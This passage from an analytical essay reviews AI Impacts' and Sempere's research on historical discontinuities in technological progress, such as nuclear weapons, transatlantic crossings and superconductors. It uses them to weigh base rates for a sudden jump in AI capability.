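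The hyperbola fits the warships well, and using it removes all eleven moderate discontinuities that AI Impacts otherwise finds in the navy's tonnage. AI Impacts still lists the *Great Eastern* as a large discontinuity. It says that exponential curves are much more common in technology, and that it doesn't know why ship sizes would follow a hyperbola.

When a metric falls as technology improves, a discontinuity can be smaller when measured against a linear trend than on a logarithmic scale. Sempere studied the time it takes to travel around the world, which Yuri Gagarin cut to under two hours in 1961. His flight was one year ahead of the linear trend but 27.5 years ahead on a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time counts as the same amount of progress. The logarithmic scale is clearly better here, because the linear trend would soon have predicted negative travel times.

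### Judging which jumps are robust

If past data are sparse or noisy, a new record will often miss the trend line researchers have drawn. AI Impacts therefore had a researcher, Grace, judge whether each discontinuity clearly departed from an established trend, and it calls those that did "robust". She required a larger jump if the trend was ambiguous (Grace, 2020, *Discontinuous progress in history*).

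Grace's judgments greatly affect the results, since about three quarters of the events the formula picks out are not robust. The Washington Monument is one of these, because height records had not been rising steadily. Another is the Meidum Pyramid, the second in a series of Egyptian pyramids that each broke the height record. The formula puts it more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, but she thought it unclear what anyone should have expected after the Pyramid of Djoser, which had already broken the trend forty years earlier.

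Grace made these judgments knowing what had happened and having already argued that jumps are rare, so a sceptic could suspect her of calling a trend unclear too readily. She published her judgment on each case, so critics can check each one.

Even the robust cases can rest on very little data. AI Impacts compares the Pyramid of Djoser, 62.5 metres tall, with an exponential trend from 5 metres in 10,000 BC to 13 metres in 4000 BC. This puts the pyramid about 8,500 years ahead of the trend. Grace doubts the 13-metre figure because it seems to leave out a temple about as tall as the structure beneath it. Changing the height to 26 metres would reduce the discontinuity to about 1,800 years, which still counts as large, as Grace expected.

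Other robust cases are much closer to the boundary. The longest bridge span grew from 577 feet in 1826 to 1,850 feet in 1929, and two years later the George Washington Bridge reached about 3,500 feet. AI Impacts treats the earlier trend as a straight line, which puts the bridge 132 years ahead of it. An exponential through the same points would put the bridge about 54 years ahead, making it a moderate discontinuity.

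Treating every trend as exponential would also have dropped five of AI Impacts' ten large robust events below 100 years: the George Washington Bridge, the second Atlantic telegraph cable, a German long-range gun from the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a superconductor from 1987. AI Impacts thought a straight line described each of these trends better, and even with exponential trends all five would still be more than ten years ahead of trend. The evidence that these technologies jumped is therefore stronger than the evidence that they jumped by a century.

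AI Impacts says the project probably also contains many minor errors, judging by how often it has found and corrected them. In January 2023 it added a note to its study of telecommunications saying that the page had uncorrected errors, but that they probably didn't affect the finding that there were no discontinuities. Grace would not be surprised if further work changed one or two entries in the list of robust events, but she would be surprised if it added or removed more than three. That seems a fair allowance for errors in the data, but even with the same data, using exponential trends throughout would move half of the large robust events into the moderate class.

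## What the search through history found

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas of technology and found 88 substantial discontinuities, of which 39 were large. Grace judged 14 of the large ones to be robust. A single event can put several metrics ahead of their trends, so the 88 discontinuities come from 63 events, and the 14 large robust ones come from ten. The Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the 14 because it was ahead of three overlapping trends in structure height. The *Great Eastern* was ahead on two measures of ship size, and the first non-stop transatlantic flight was ahead on the speed of carrying passengers and the speed of carrying weapons.

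| Event | Date | What jumped | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 years |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 years |
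| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached by any human means | 227 years |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 years |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 years |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
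| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 years |

The figure for the *Great Eastern* assumes an exponential trend.

Eighteen of the 38 trends had no substantial discontinuity, and 12 had a large, robust one. Because AI Impacts had gone looking for jumps, their frequency in this sample is a loose upper limit for technology in general. Grace wrote that large discontinuities were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. Many early suggestions had turned out to be smooth, which she had taken as a sign that there were few jumps to find, but the team later came across many in places where it was not particularly looking.

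Some of the ten events seem to reflect what people wanted to build more than what they had just learned to do. The German army used the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away. Its shells rose about 25 miles, but they carried little explosive and could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time before anyone thought it worth building. The George Washington Bridge joined New York City to New Jersey, where a crossing was unusually valuable. Its designer also relied on an unconfirmed theory that longer decks need less stiffening, and made the deck far thinner for its length than usual. Grace is not sure why the span was so long.

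Nuclear weapons, the Atlantic crossings and the superconductor are more useful for understanding how a technology itself can jump.

### Nuclear weapons

In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was five million times as powerful, as Grace notes in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (2015). AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that the 1945 jump equalled about 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and more than 3,000 years when measured against each of the other trends considered. Because the jump is so large on every trend, it is one of the most secure cases in the collection.

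Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, explained the jump mainly by the gap in energy per kilogram between chemical and nuclear materials. Chemical reactions draw on the electromagnetic force, and nuclear reactions on the much stronger force that holds atomic nuclei together. A kilogram of TNT stores 4.6 megajoules, and a kilogram of hydrogen, the richest chemical fuel in her comparison, stores 142. The poorest nuclear material, tritium, stores about 580,000 megajoules per kilogram, and uranium in a breeder reactor about 80 million. Moving from chemical to nuclear energy therefore multiplies the energy per kilogram by at least 4,000, with no materials in between.

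The gap does not fully explain the jump, because the first nuclear weapons might have released only a tiny part of this energy. New technologies often start that way. Jet-propelled cars could in principle go far faster than piston-engined cars, but the first ones to take the speed record beat it only narrowly, and the large gains came later. Grace thinks critical mass made such a weak start impossible for nuclear weapons. In a chain reaction, neutrons from one splitting atom split others. If there is too little material, or it is too loosely contained, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Changes that would make a weapon weaker for its weight therefore also tend to stop it working at all.

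A commenter on Grace's post objected that weak nuclear weapons do exist. A weapon using reactor-grade plutonium can blow itself apart before releasing much energy, and the American Davy Crockett had a yield of only about ten tons of TNT. The reply was that the Davy Crockett looks much closer to other nuclear weapons in power per unit of weight. It also matters whether a weak weapon would have been much easier to make in 1945, because if it would have been just as hard, nobody had a reason to build one first. The exchange didn't settle that question, so the energy gap is the better supported half of Grace's explanation.

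Grace points out that Yudkowsky's example of the nuclear pile in Chicago concerns a different kind of jump. A single pile goes quickly from almost inert to highly reactive as people add material, whereas the 7,000 years measure the difference between the best explosives of successive dates.

Nuclear weapons were also unusual in that physicists mostly began to think them possible only around 1939, and the United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, on the Manhattan Project to build them. The spending made the weapons arrive sooner, but Grace doubts that it explains the size of the jump. If no weak version could be built along the way, a small research programme running for centuries would have ended in the same jump.

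Because of the late discovery, nuclear weapons may be a weaker example of the argument about gun makers than they seem. They were suddenly very powerful but also enormously expensive, which appears to fit the argument. But as Grace notes in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015), nobody had spent the 1930s waiting for their price to fall. The United States began to build them almost as soon as physicists believed they were possible, so they might easily have been cost-effective from the start.

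They apparently were not. AI Impacts estimated what it cost to buy the explosive energy of one ton of TNT, in 2014 dollars:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,400 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946, cost of one more bomb | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs, 1946, average including development | $111,000 |
| American nuclear weapons planned in 2013 | $400 |

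These estimates are rough. The figure for the cost of one more bomb comes from what a pilot told an admiral just before take-off. The 1920 prices cover only the explosive material, so they understate the cost of a finished conventional bomb. AI Impacts also lacks a long series of earlier prices, so it cannot calculate a discontinuity. It concludes only that nuclear weapons did not clearly improve cost-effectiveness at first, and that the evidence is weak.

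Grace suggests that the war may explain the match in cost. Atomic bombs were so powerful that the United States could spend much more to get them quickly, for instance by enriching uranium in several ways at once, up to the point where they were no better value than ordinary bombs. She calls her guesses "pretty speculative". She also points out that cost per unit of energy leaves out delivery. One plane could carry an atomic bomb, while the same energy in small bombs needed many planes and crews, which seem to have cost much more than the bombs. A general would care about the total cost of delivering that energy, which may have fallen suddenly.

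### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten events set records for crossing the Atlantic: two telegraph cables, a plane and a missile. People were already using telegraphs, planes and rockets over shorter distances. Each technology could affect the Atlantic record only once it could span the ocean, and by then it was far faster than the previous record holder.

The Wright Flyer of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, too small a lead for AI Impacts to count as a discontinuity. But early planes flew only hundreds of feet, and a crossing needed a range of about 1,600 miles. While designers extended the range, they also made planes faster, and plane speeds grew more quickly than ship speeds. In 1919 John Alcock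 and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours, averaging 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Atlantic record jumped that far because planes had been improving for 16 years before one made the crossing.

With missiles, the range and the speed are tied together by physics. A ballistic missile has no power for most of its flight and travels like a thrown stone. A stone thrown at speed *v* and an angle of 45 degrees lands at a distance of *v*² ÷ *g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, and its horizontal speed is *v* ÷ √2. Ignoring air resistance and the curve of the Earth, this gives:

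horizontal speed = √(*g* × range ÷ 2)

A ballistic missile needs a speed of about 6,900 knots to travel 1,600 miles. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* estimates that the Soviet R-7, first successfully tested in August 1957, travelled at about 10,000 knots. To be less than a hundred years ahead of the trend, it would have had to travel at under 2,314 knots, and a missile that slow comes down within 300 kilometres. Any ballistic missile able to cross the ocean in 1957 would therefore have produced a large discontinuity.

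Grace notes that this jump was predictable. Anyone comparing the two technologies could have seen that rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds, worked out how fast a rocket must go to cross an ocean, and forecast that the record would jump when rockets reached that speed. If rockets had improved only as fast as planes, there would have been no jump. The jump could not have been predicted from the Atlantic record alone, because the record did not reflect improvements in rockets that could not yet cross the ocean.

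How large an advance the first transatlantic telegraph cable was depends heavily on the metric. AI Impacts measured the time to send a 140-character message, and on that metric the cable was more than 2,000 years ahead of the previous trend. But the cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, and the fastest ships crossed in about nine days, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable also lasted only six weeks, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed*.

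### A new class of superconductors

A superconductor loses all electrical resistance below a certain temperature. The first one known, mercury in 1911, had to be colder than 4.2 kelvin, or 4.2 degrees above absolute zero. Over the next 75 years researchers found materials that worked at higher temperatures, raising the record by an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1957 physicists developed a theory of why superconductors work, which many understood to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin.

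The previous records came from metals and alloys. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller turned to oxides in 1983, and in 1986 they found a ceramic that was superconducting at 35 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* puts this 26 years ahead of the trend, though Grace does not consider this discontinuity robust. The discovery was surprising mainly because of the theory. A year later a related ceramic, YBa2Cu3O7, reached 93 kelvin. At the trend rate of 0.41 kelvin a year, the extra 58 kelvin would have taken about 141 years instead of one, so the discontinuity is 140 years. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year and had passed 130 kelvin by 1993.

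Unlike with the missile, the physics here did not force a single leap. Bednorz and Müller had opened up a group of materials with many good candidates, and other researchers quickly found better ones. The large robust jump came from the second discovery in the group, after a modest first one. This fits Christiano's view that a slightly worse version comes first, but the first discovery came only a year earlier, and the record had barely moved for decades before that. The case is also a good example of Yudkowsky's point about untried approaches. Researchers had spent 75 years using up the gains available from familiar materials without reducing the gains available from oxides.

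Grace noticed that superconductors and nuclear weapons both involved a big revision of basic science, but she was wary of generalizing from them. She counted about 70 scientific advances of similar importance in the twentieth century, and most, including penicillin, did not lead to a jump on her list.

### Where AI Impacts found no jump

Doctors began to treat syphilis with penicillin in the 1940s, and people generally credit the drug with the steep fall in the disease. AI Impacts looked for a discontinuity in four metrics. American deaths from syphilis fell quickly, but their sharpest departure from the trend equaled only five years of progress. It came in about 1940, two years before there was enough American penicillin to treat ten people. Reported cases fell by around 80% in the fifteen years after 1941, but no single drop equaled more than four years of progress. There were only three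 years of earlier data for this comparison.

Slow distribution could have hidden a sudden improvement in the drug itself, so AI Impacts also compared treatments. The previous treatment, a combination of arsenic and bismuth, cured more than 90% of the patients who completed it. An early figure for penicillin was 85%. The big difference was that nearly everyone could finish the penicillin treatment, which took about eight days. Arsenic and bismuth took about a year and could be seriously toxic, and perhaps only a quarter of patients received enough to cure them.

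If those figures are right, the share of patients cured may have risen almost fourfold. AI Impacts still doubts that this was a large discontinuity, because the preceding decades had also brought enormous progress. Until 1910, patients were usually treated with mercury, often for years, which killed many of them and may not have worked. But AI Impacts could not find numbers for the overall burden of treatment, so its negative finding there is a guess, and much weaker than its finding about deaths.

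Engineers compare telecommunications systems by multiplying their data rate by the distance they can carry data. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020), optical fibre put this measure 27 years ahead of an ordinary exponential trend. AI Impacts preferred a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially, and on that curve the jump disappears. A critic could object that AI Impacts kept an ordinary exponential for the *Great Eastern*, even though a faster-growing curve fitted the warships well.

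The equipment of the time supports AI Impacts here. The best coaxial cable of 1975 carried 274 megabits per second and needed a device to boost the signal about every kilometre. The first commercial fibre system carried 45 megabits per second but could go up to ten kilometres between boosters. Speed multiplied by distance therefore rose by about 64%, or about five years of progress at the usual rate of 11% a year. The historical data had left out the better coaxial cables, which made the step to fibre look bigger than it was. Total data capacity across the Atlantic also rose without a substantial discontinuity between 1956 and 2018, though it grew unusually fast around the dot-com boom and then stagnated for about fifteen years.

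Particle accelerators, which depend on basic physics as directly as explosives do, showed no discontinuity of more than ten years on any of three measures: the energy of each particle, the energy available in a collision, and the ratio of a particle's energy to its energy at rest. Grace also found that the eight trends most closely related to basic physics were not especially jumpy, so the gap between chemical and nuclear energy is unusual even within physics.

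Famous inventions often turned out to be less sudden than their reputations suggest. Eli Whitney's cotton gin put the amount of cotton a worker could clean in a day 10 to 25 years ahead of trend, but the earlier figures are too doubtful to firmly establish the jump. American cotton production rose as fast before Whitney's gin as it did afterwards. Breech-loading rifles had no clear effect on firing rate, because other guns could already fire about as quickly.

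### Features and performance

If the argument from competition is right, the things people try hardest to improve should improve smoothly. To compare different kinds of metric, AI Impacts separated *features* from *performance proxies*. A feature, such as a ship's size, is desirable but far from being the technology's purpose. A performance proxy, such as the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, is close to that purpose. AI Impacts also separated products, which people use, from technical measures such as the energy of a particle.

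| Kind of metric | Trends | Discontinuities per trend | Large ones per trend | Trends with any |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 81% |
| Technical features | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 50% |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 0.3 | 0 | 33% |
| All others | 8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 13% |

Product features had about fourteen times as many discontinuities per trend as product performance proxies. Three other metrics, such as the real price of books, were meant to capture the value of a technology after costs, and none of them had a discontinuity.

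The difference is in the direction Christiano's argument predicts, but it is weaker evidence than the ratio suggests. The comparison includes only six product performance proxies, and the 16 product features overlap a great deal. Four of the features measure the height of structures in slightly different ways, and each has between five and eight discontinuities, so tall structures alone supply 20 to 32 of the category's 73. Two measures of the same navy's warships supply another 17. It is fairer to compare the share of trends with any discontinuity, which is 81% for features and 33% for performance proxies, because this counts each trend only once. That difference is much smaller, and the 33% is only two of the six proxies.

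Grace also suggested that people who proposed cases may have been better at spotting jumps in features, which are easy to see and measure. The value of a technology is much harder to measure, so researchers could easily miss a jump in it. She listed the effect of effort as a question still to investigate. The categories describe how close a metric is to a technology's purpose, and nobody measured how much money or work went into improving each metric.

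The Atlantic passenger records come closer to testing whether discontinuities are rarer when people try harder. From 1841 to 1909 the data follow the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the fastest liner, which shipping companies were eager to win. AI Impacts found only one discontinuity in that period, of ten years. Once planes held the record, people seem to have cared less about it. A plane from 1965 set the subsonic record in 1979, in what sounds like an unplanned attempt. Between 1938 and 1974 there were four discontinuities of 19 to 25 years. AI Impacts says this "weakly supports" a link between discontinuities and lack of attention.

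The transatlantic telegraph is a strong counterexample to the idea that effort makes progress smooth. People plainly wanted faster messages between Europe and America. Promoters tried to lay a cable five times in nine years, and New York held a parade when one worked. Message speed still jumped by over 2,000 years of progress at the previous rate, because effort can smooth progress only if partial success is possible, and a cable that reaches halfway across an ocean carries no messages to the other side.

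### Jumps and changes in growth rate

Fifteen of the 38 trends had at least one sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of them such a change coincided with a discontinuity. At most one of the 18 trends without a discontinuity had a sharp change, so sharp changes and discontinuities are closely associated in this sample.

Superconductors are one example, and aircraft speed is another. The Fairey Delta 2's 1956 speed record was 19 years ahead of the trend, and average growth in the record went from 16 to 129 miles per hour a year. The brightness of artificial light had been growing by around half a percent a year until 1943, when researchers produced intense flashes with explosives and argon gas. Over the next 65 years, it grew by an average of 90% a year, mostly because of lasers. The printing press had a similar effect over a longer period. Book production in Western Europe had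 been doubling every 104 years, and began to double every 43.

Part of the association comes from AI Impacts' method, which can count a change of pace alone as a discontinuity. The figures therefore can't establish that a jump causes faster progress, or that the two are separate events that tend to occur together.

Grace calls the link a quick observation that someone should check before relying on it, and says her counts may be slightly off. If the link is real, people should expect more fast progress after a discontinuity. A jump would then be more dangerous than its size alone suggests, because people would have less time to adapt before the next advance. But fast progress doesn't always follow a jump. Egyptian builders went from 62.5 metres at Djoser to 146.5 metres in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

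## From the historical base rate to AI

AI Impacts collected these cases to get a starting estimate for AI. A forecaster who knew only that AI is a technology could start from the base rate, which is how often technologies jump, and adjust it for anything unusual about AI. The 2018 argument relies heavily on this base rate, because AI Impacts said only that it had found no convincing reason to expect a large jump in AI "above the extremely low base rate for all technologies". It did not try to prove that AI will progress smoothly.

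AI Impacts gave no figure for that rate in 2018. It had verified about five jumps of more than ten years, knew of several other likely ones, and had not finished looking. By April 2020 it had found 63 such jumps, 15 of them robust. Grace now thought jumps were more common than she once had, both because some had turned up unexpectedly and because the team, using more systematic methods, was finding many that don't look remarkable on a graph. She was less sure that these unremarkable jumps mattered. They account for most of the rise from five to 63, so it is probably fairer to compare five with 15.

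AI Impacts updated the 2018 page in May 2020, six weeks after Grace's post, but kept its description of the base rate as extremely low and its mention of about five examples. This may be an oversight, though calling the rate extremely low is also easier to defend under some ways of counting than others.

### Three rates from the same data

Grace reported that, on average across the trends, large robust discontinuities occurred at a rate of 0.1% per year, made up 1.4% of new data points, and contributed 14% of total progress.

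All three can be true at once. Suppose a metric sets 70 records in 1,000 years, or about one every 14 years. Sixty-nine of them raise it by one unit each, and one raises it by 11. That one is about 140 years ahead of the trend, so it counts as a large discontinuity. It accounts for one year in 1,000 (0.1%), one record in 70 (1.4%), and 11 of the 80 units gained (14%). Discontinuities are big by definition, so a few of them can contribute a lot of the progress.

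The rates answer different questions. If the chance of a jump is *r* on each of *n* occasions, and the occasions are independent, then:

chance of at least one jump = 1 − (1 − *r*)^*n*

| Question about large robust jumps | Rate | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Will one trend jump within 30 years? | 0.1% a year | 3% |
| Will at least one of 20 trends jump within 30 years? | 0.1% a year | 45% |
| Will one trend jump in its next 20 records? | 1.4% a record | 25% |
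| Will a trend pass some given level in a jump? | 14% of progress | 14% |

All four answers assume that AI's trends behave like AI Impacts' sample and that the rate stays constant.

The 45% figure also holds only if the 20 trends jump independently. Measures of AI ability probably don't, since one new model can raise many test scores at once. If all 20 always jumped together, they would count as a single trend and the probability would be 3% again. For a set of related AI metrics, it should be somewhere between 3% and 45%.

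The per-record and yearly rates give about the same result for an average trend, even though the 25% looks inconsistent with the 3%. At one record every 14 years, 20 records take 280 years, and over 280 years the yearly rate gives 24%. The two rates give different results for fields that set records more often, as AI does. Inventions cause jumps and the mere passing of time does not, which is a reason to count records. But AI Impacts measures jumps in years, so a record has to be worth more ordinary ones to count as a large discontinuity in a faster field. It has to be worth about eight in the invented trend, and about 1,200 in a field with a new record every month. The per-record rate of 1.4% is therefore much too high for large discontinuities in a fast field, though it might be about right for jumps that are large compared with that field's usual steps.

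The 14% is probably the most relevant figure for the arrival of AGI. The question is whether AI will pass a particular level, roughly human ability, gradually or in one leap, and Grace describes the 14% as the chance of "a given level of progress" arising in a large robust discontinuity. But the figure averages trends that had at least one such jump, where jumps supplied 38% of the progress, with trends that had none. A forecaster therefore has to judge which group AI belongs to.

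### Biases in the rates

AI Impacts wanted to learn roughly how easy it is to find large jumps and in what circumstances they occur. It did not try to measure how often they occur in a well-defined class of metrics, partly because good data are rare.

AI Impacts favored trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, which could have raised the rates a lot. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had a large robust discontinuity. If only one trend in five would seem to anyone like a candidate for a jump, and the rest never jump, the rate for all trends would be about 6%, but nobody knows the real proportion of candidates.

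Ancient series bias the yearly rate in the other direction. The data on building heights start in 10,000 BC, so a single jump spread over 12,000 years adds very little to the rate. AI Impacts reduced this problem by calculating a rate for each trend and averaging them. Pooling all the trends' years gave only about 0.02% a year. For example, if one trend had a jump in 12,000 years and another had a jump in 100, averaging their rates would give about 0.5% a year, while pooling them would give two jumps in 12,100 years, or less than 0.02% a year.

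The modern rate is probably above 0.1% a year. Eleven of the 14 large robust discontinuities came after 1800. If all 38 trends had run from 1800 to 2020, they would have covered about 8,400 years in total, which gives a rate of 0.13% a year. Many covered much less, so the rate within the sample must be higher. Grace says the concentration after 1800 could reflect better records or be related to faster progress. She sees no obvious sign that discontinuities have become more frequent since then, and seven of the nine robust events since 1900 had happened by 1960.

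Missing data can create false jumps or hide real ones. Two obscure cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appear to be more than a thousand years ahead of the trend, perhaps only because AI Impacts doesn't know about the machines that came before them. For seven other trends, data were mostly so scarce that AI Impacts could only check whether one particular invention was a jump, and it found no discontinuities. It also studied some trends for only part of their history, and would have missed jumps at other times.

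Since nobody has measured these biases, the 0.1% figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Grace said she would like to see a more random sample of trends.

### Sempere's survey of 50 technologies

Sempere tried to provide one. His earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, had warned that the *Great Eastern* is weak evidence about base rates, because someone had suggested it to him for being surprising. In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, he instead took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors were presumably not thinking about discontinuities, so the list should be less biased than a collection of suggested jumps.

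He read about each technology quickly, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever jumped. This let him include jumps that nobody had measured. He answered yes for 19 technologies, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the jumps "big", which is 24% of the list:

- aviation, spaceflight and rockets
- nuclear technology, petroleum and aluminium
- printing, radio, radar and the transistor
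- the automobile
- the polymerase chain reaction, which copies DNA

Sempere (2020) gave his reasons briefly in *Added techprior database*. For aviation, he credited the Wright brothers, "who were more analytical and capable than any before them". He admitted that someone interested in discontinuities might see too many of them, and suggested pooling several people's judgments.

To compare his result with AI Impacts' figures, he assumes that a closer study would find that a third of his big cases are large and robust. That leaves four technologies out of 50, or 8%, which he rounds to 10%. He suspects this is too strict, because AI Impacts' test for robustness excludes jumps that probably happened but for which the data is poor. He was surprised, for instance, that it excluded the fall in book prices after the printing press.

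Sempere also estimated a yearly rate. For each technology except printing, he counted the years to its first big jump, starting from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later. The 11 waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which suggests a chance of about 1% a year for technologies that jump at all. Multiplying this by 10% gives 0.1% a year for any technology, the same as AI Impacts' figure. The match is weaker evidence than it looks because it depends on the assumption that closer study would confirm a third of the cases, and Sempere could have defended a half or a fifth almost as well.

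#### Criticism of the categories

A member of the AI Impacts team pointed out that the two projects measured different stages of the same search. Sempere had estimated how many technologies look like promising candidates for a jump, while the 32% is the share of promising candidates that AI Impacts confirmed. The team had already studied eight of Sempere's 50 technologies, including seven he had marked as plausibly big, and had confirmed large robust jumps in three. If the same share of all 12 technologies he marked as plausibly big were confirmed, about 10% of his 50 technologies would have had a large robust jump, close to his own estimate. Sempere found this somewhat reassuring, but noted that eight cases are too few to prove much.

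The same critic worried about the size of Sempere's categories, which range from robotics, with many separate technologies, to condoms, with only a few. Even if jumps are very rare, a broad field may well contain one, so the rate for a single technology should be lower than the rate for Sempere's categories. Sempere checked this by sorting the categories into broad and narrow ones. Big jumps appeared in 24% of each group, but medium jumps appeared in 29% of the broad categories and 10% of the narrow ones. These results give the worry some support, though Sempere sorted the categories by intuition after he had judged the jumps.

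Other critics doubted individual cases. Petroleum use took off after 1850, but people often switch quickly when a better product appears, and the switch doesn't mean that the cost of heating or lighting a home suddenly fell. Ford made car production much faster, but cars had only just become a commercial product, so few people had been trying to speed up production. Sempere included the transistor because of the MOSFET, a design that allowed far more transistors to fit in a small space. He agreed that it was worse than its rival for the first few years, and a critic noted that the number of calculations a dollar could buy kept rising at about the same rate when it appeared. These objections seem right if the question is whether performance jumped in something people were already trying hard to improve, but Sempere was asking the looser question of whether a field had changed suddenly.

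One commenter objected that almost anything, including the Industrial Revolution, looks continuous to someone who digs through enough archives afterwards. The commenter thought it would be better to ask whether a change was sudden for other large groups that had to make decisions about it. Progress in large ships, for example, may have been continuous for Europeans, but it hardly was for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that he had not explained jumps away like this. He had counted radar as a big discontinuity, even though engineers improved it through several versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective.

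The commenter's test is closer to what matters for safety, since people need time to respond. But its result depends on a group's access to information as well as on the technology. The Aztecs would have been just as surprised if European ships had improved slowly for a thousand years.

### A jump at one point on the curve

Sempere's 24% is the chance of a big jump at any time in a technology's history. The dispute about AGI concerns a jump near human level, and a field can jump early on and then pass that level smoothly. One critic found 24% reasonable for a field's whole history, but said it was easily compatible with a 5% chance of a jump in one part of the progress curve.

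Together, the two studies give a rough estimate of the chance that a technology passes any given level in a jump. If Sempere is right that 8% of technologies have a large robust jump, and jumps supply 38% of progress in those technologies, as in AI Impacts' sample, the chance is 0.08 × 0.38, or about 3%. Using his 24% instead of 8% gives about 9%. Both are below Grace's 14%, as one would expect if her sample contains too many jumps. All of these figures are low enough to make gradual progress the natural first guess, but too high for a forecaster to ignore the possibility of a jump.

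Sempere's own estimate for AI was much higher. He guessed a 30% chance that AI will have a large robust discontinuity at some point, and a yearly chance of about 2% if it does, which together give about 14% over 30 years. He said he had not reached the numbers in a principled way, and that they might apply only while humans do the research. One of his reasons for the higher estimate was that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, might have been a discontinuity, though several commenters disputed this.

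### Which technologies AI resembles

Most of the remaining disagreement is about the reference class, the group of past technologies that AI should be compared with. Christiano compares AI with other large industries. He also uses the historical record to answer general arguments for a jump. He argues that if hidden ideas often led to sudden jumps, they should have done so in solar panels, rockets and semiconductors too, and the base rate would already reflect it. AI Impacts answers several arguments for a jump in the same way. This is a good reply to any argument that applies to technology in general, but it doesn't answer an argument that AI is unlike other technologies.

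Critics reply that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of a field. Startups sometimes succeed where large companies with plenty of money and reason to try have failed. An observer can say afterwards that the startup was working in a small new field, but then such a field might also be the right comparison for the system that becomes AGI. Some of these critics expect incremental improvements to existing technology to be predictable, but not new ideas.

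Yudkowsky compares AI with new ideas, such as those behind the first flight and the first nuclear pile. New kinds of technology caused several of the ten large robust events, including the Atlantic cables and the first intercontinental missile. But a list of jumps leaves out the new kinds of technology that arrived without one, such as optical fibre, and Grace left open how many of those there were.

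A trend's past shape might also help to predict whether it will have a discontinuity. In ten of AI Impacts' trends, the researchers treated progress as linear at some times and exponential at others, and all ten had discontinuities. The 20 trends with a consistent shape were about half as likely to have one. This would favour smooth progress for an AI metric that has long followed a steady exponential. But the pattern is partly circular, because a jump can itself make a trend's shape look inconsistent.

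AI might also be a broad category, like robotics, that contains many technologies. The AI Impacts team member thought this plausible and said that a base rate as high as 42% would then be about right, but added that many of the jumps would hardly matter for safety. For example, a sudden improvement in predicting geopolitics might be alarming, but one in diagnosing cancer would not be. Another commenter, however, argued that smooth progress on one metric is only slightly reassuring, because a jump in any strategically important ability would be enough to cause concern.

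Several of AI Impacts' discontinuities came from sudden increases in spending, so the commenters also discussed whether spending on AI could jump in the same way. One of them imagined that the United States had been running a secret Manhattan Project for AI for five years, at a total cost of about $1 trillion, when the largest known projects cost about $100 million. Spending on the largest project would jump 10,000-fold on the day it finished. But AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power so quickly that the project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. The commenter took this as a reason to think jumps are less likely in AI than in other technologies.

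Even that 10,000-fold leap would fall well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires. A useful base rate for AI would have to include smaller jumps in faster fields. Sempere suggested repeating his survey with Wikipedia's timelines of computing, which would at least make the comparison more relevant to AI.

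## The comparison between chimpanzees and humans

Christiano thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Their ancestors separated only a few million years ago, and the two species have very similar brains. Yet humans have built nuclear reactors and landed on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. If a small biological change made so much difference, a small improvement to an AI might too.

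Christiano accepts that if the AI built just before AGI were like a chimpanzee, it wouldn't be very useful, and takeoff would probably be fast. But he argues that this AI won't be like a chimpanzee.

The comparison also leaves out extinct intermediate species, such as *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*. Chimpanzees are not our ancestors, and the gap between them and humans developed over a few million years. That is fast by evolutionary standards, but the gap doesn't show how large any single step was.

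### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano writes that chimps are nearly useless "because they aren't optimized to be useful". Natural selection favours traits that help animals leave more descendants, and being good at science never helped a chimpanzee do that. Groups of humans can easily outcompete groups of chimpanzees, but Christiano considers this almost a fluke, a side effect of traits that benefited individuals. Selection also won't build up a talent for science that would eventually help a species if the early stages have no immediate benefit.

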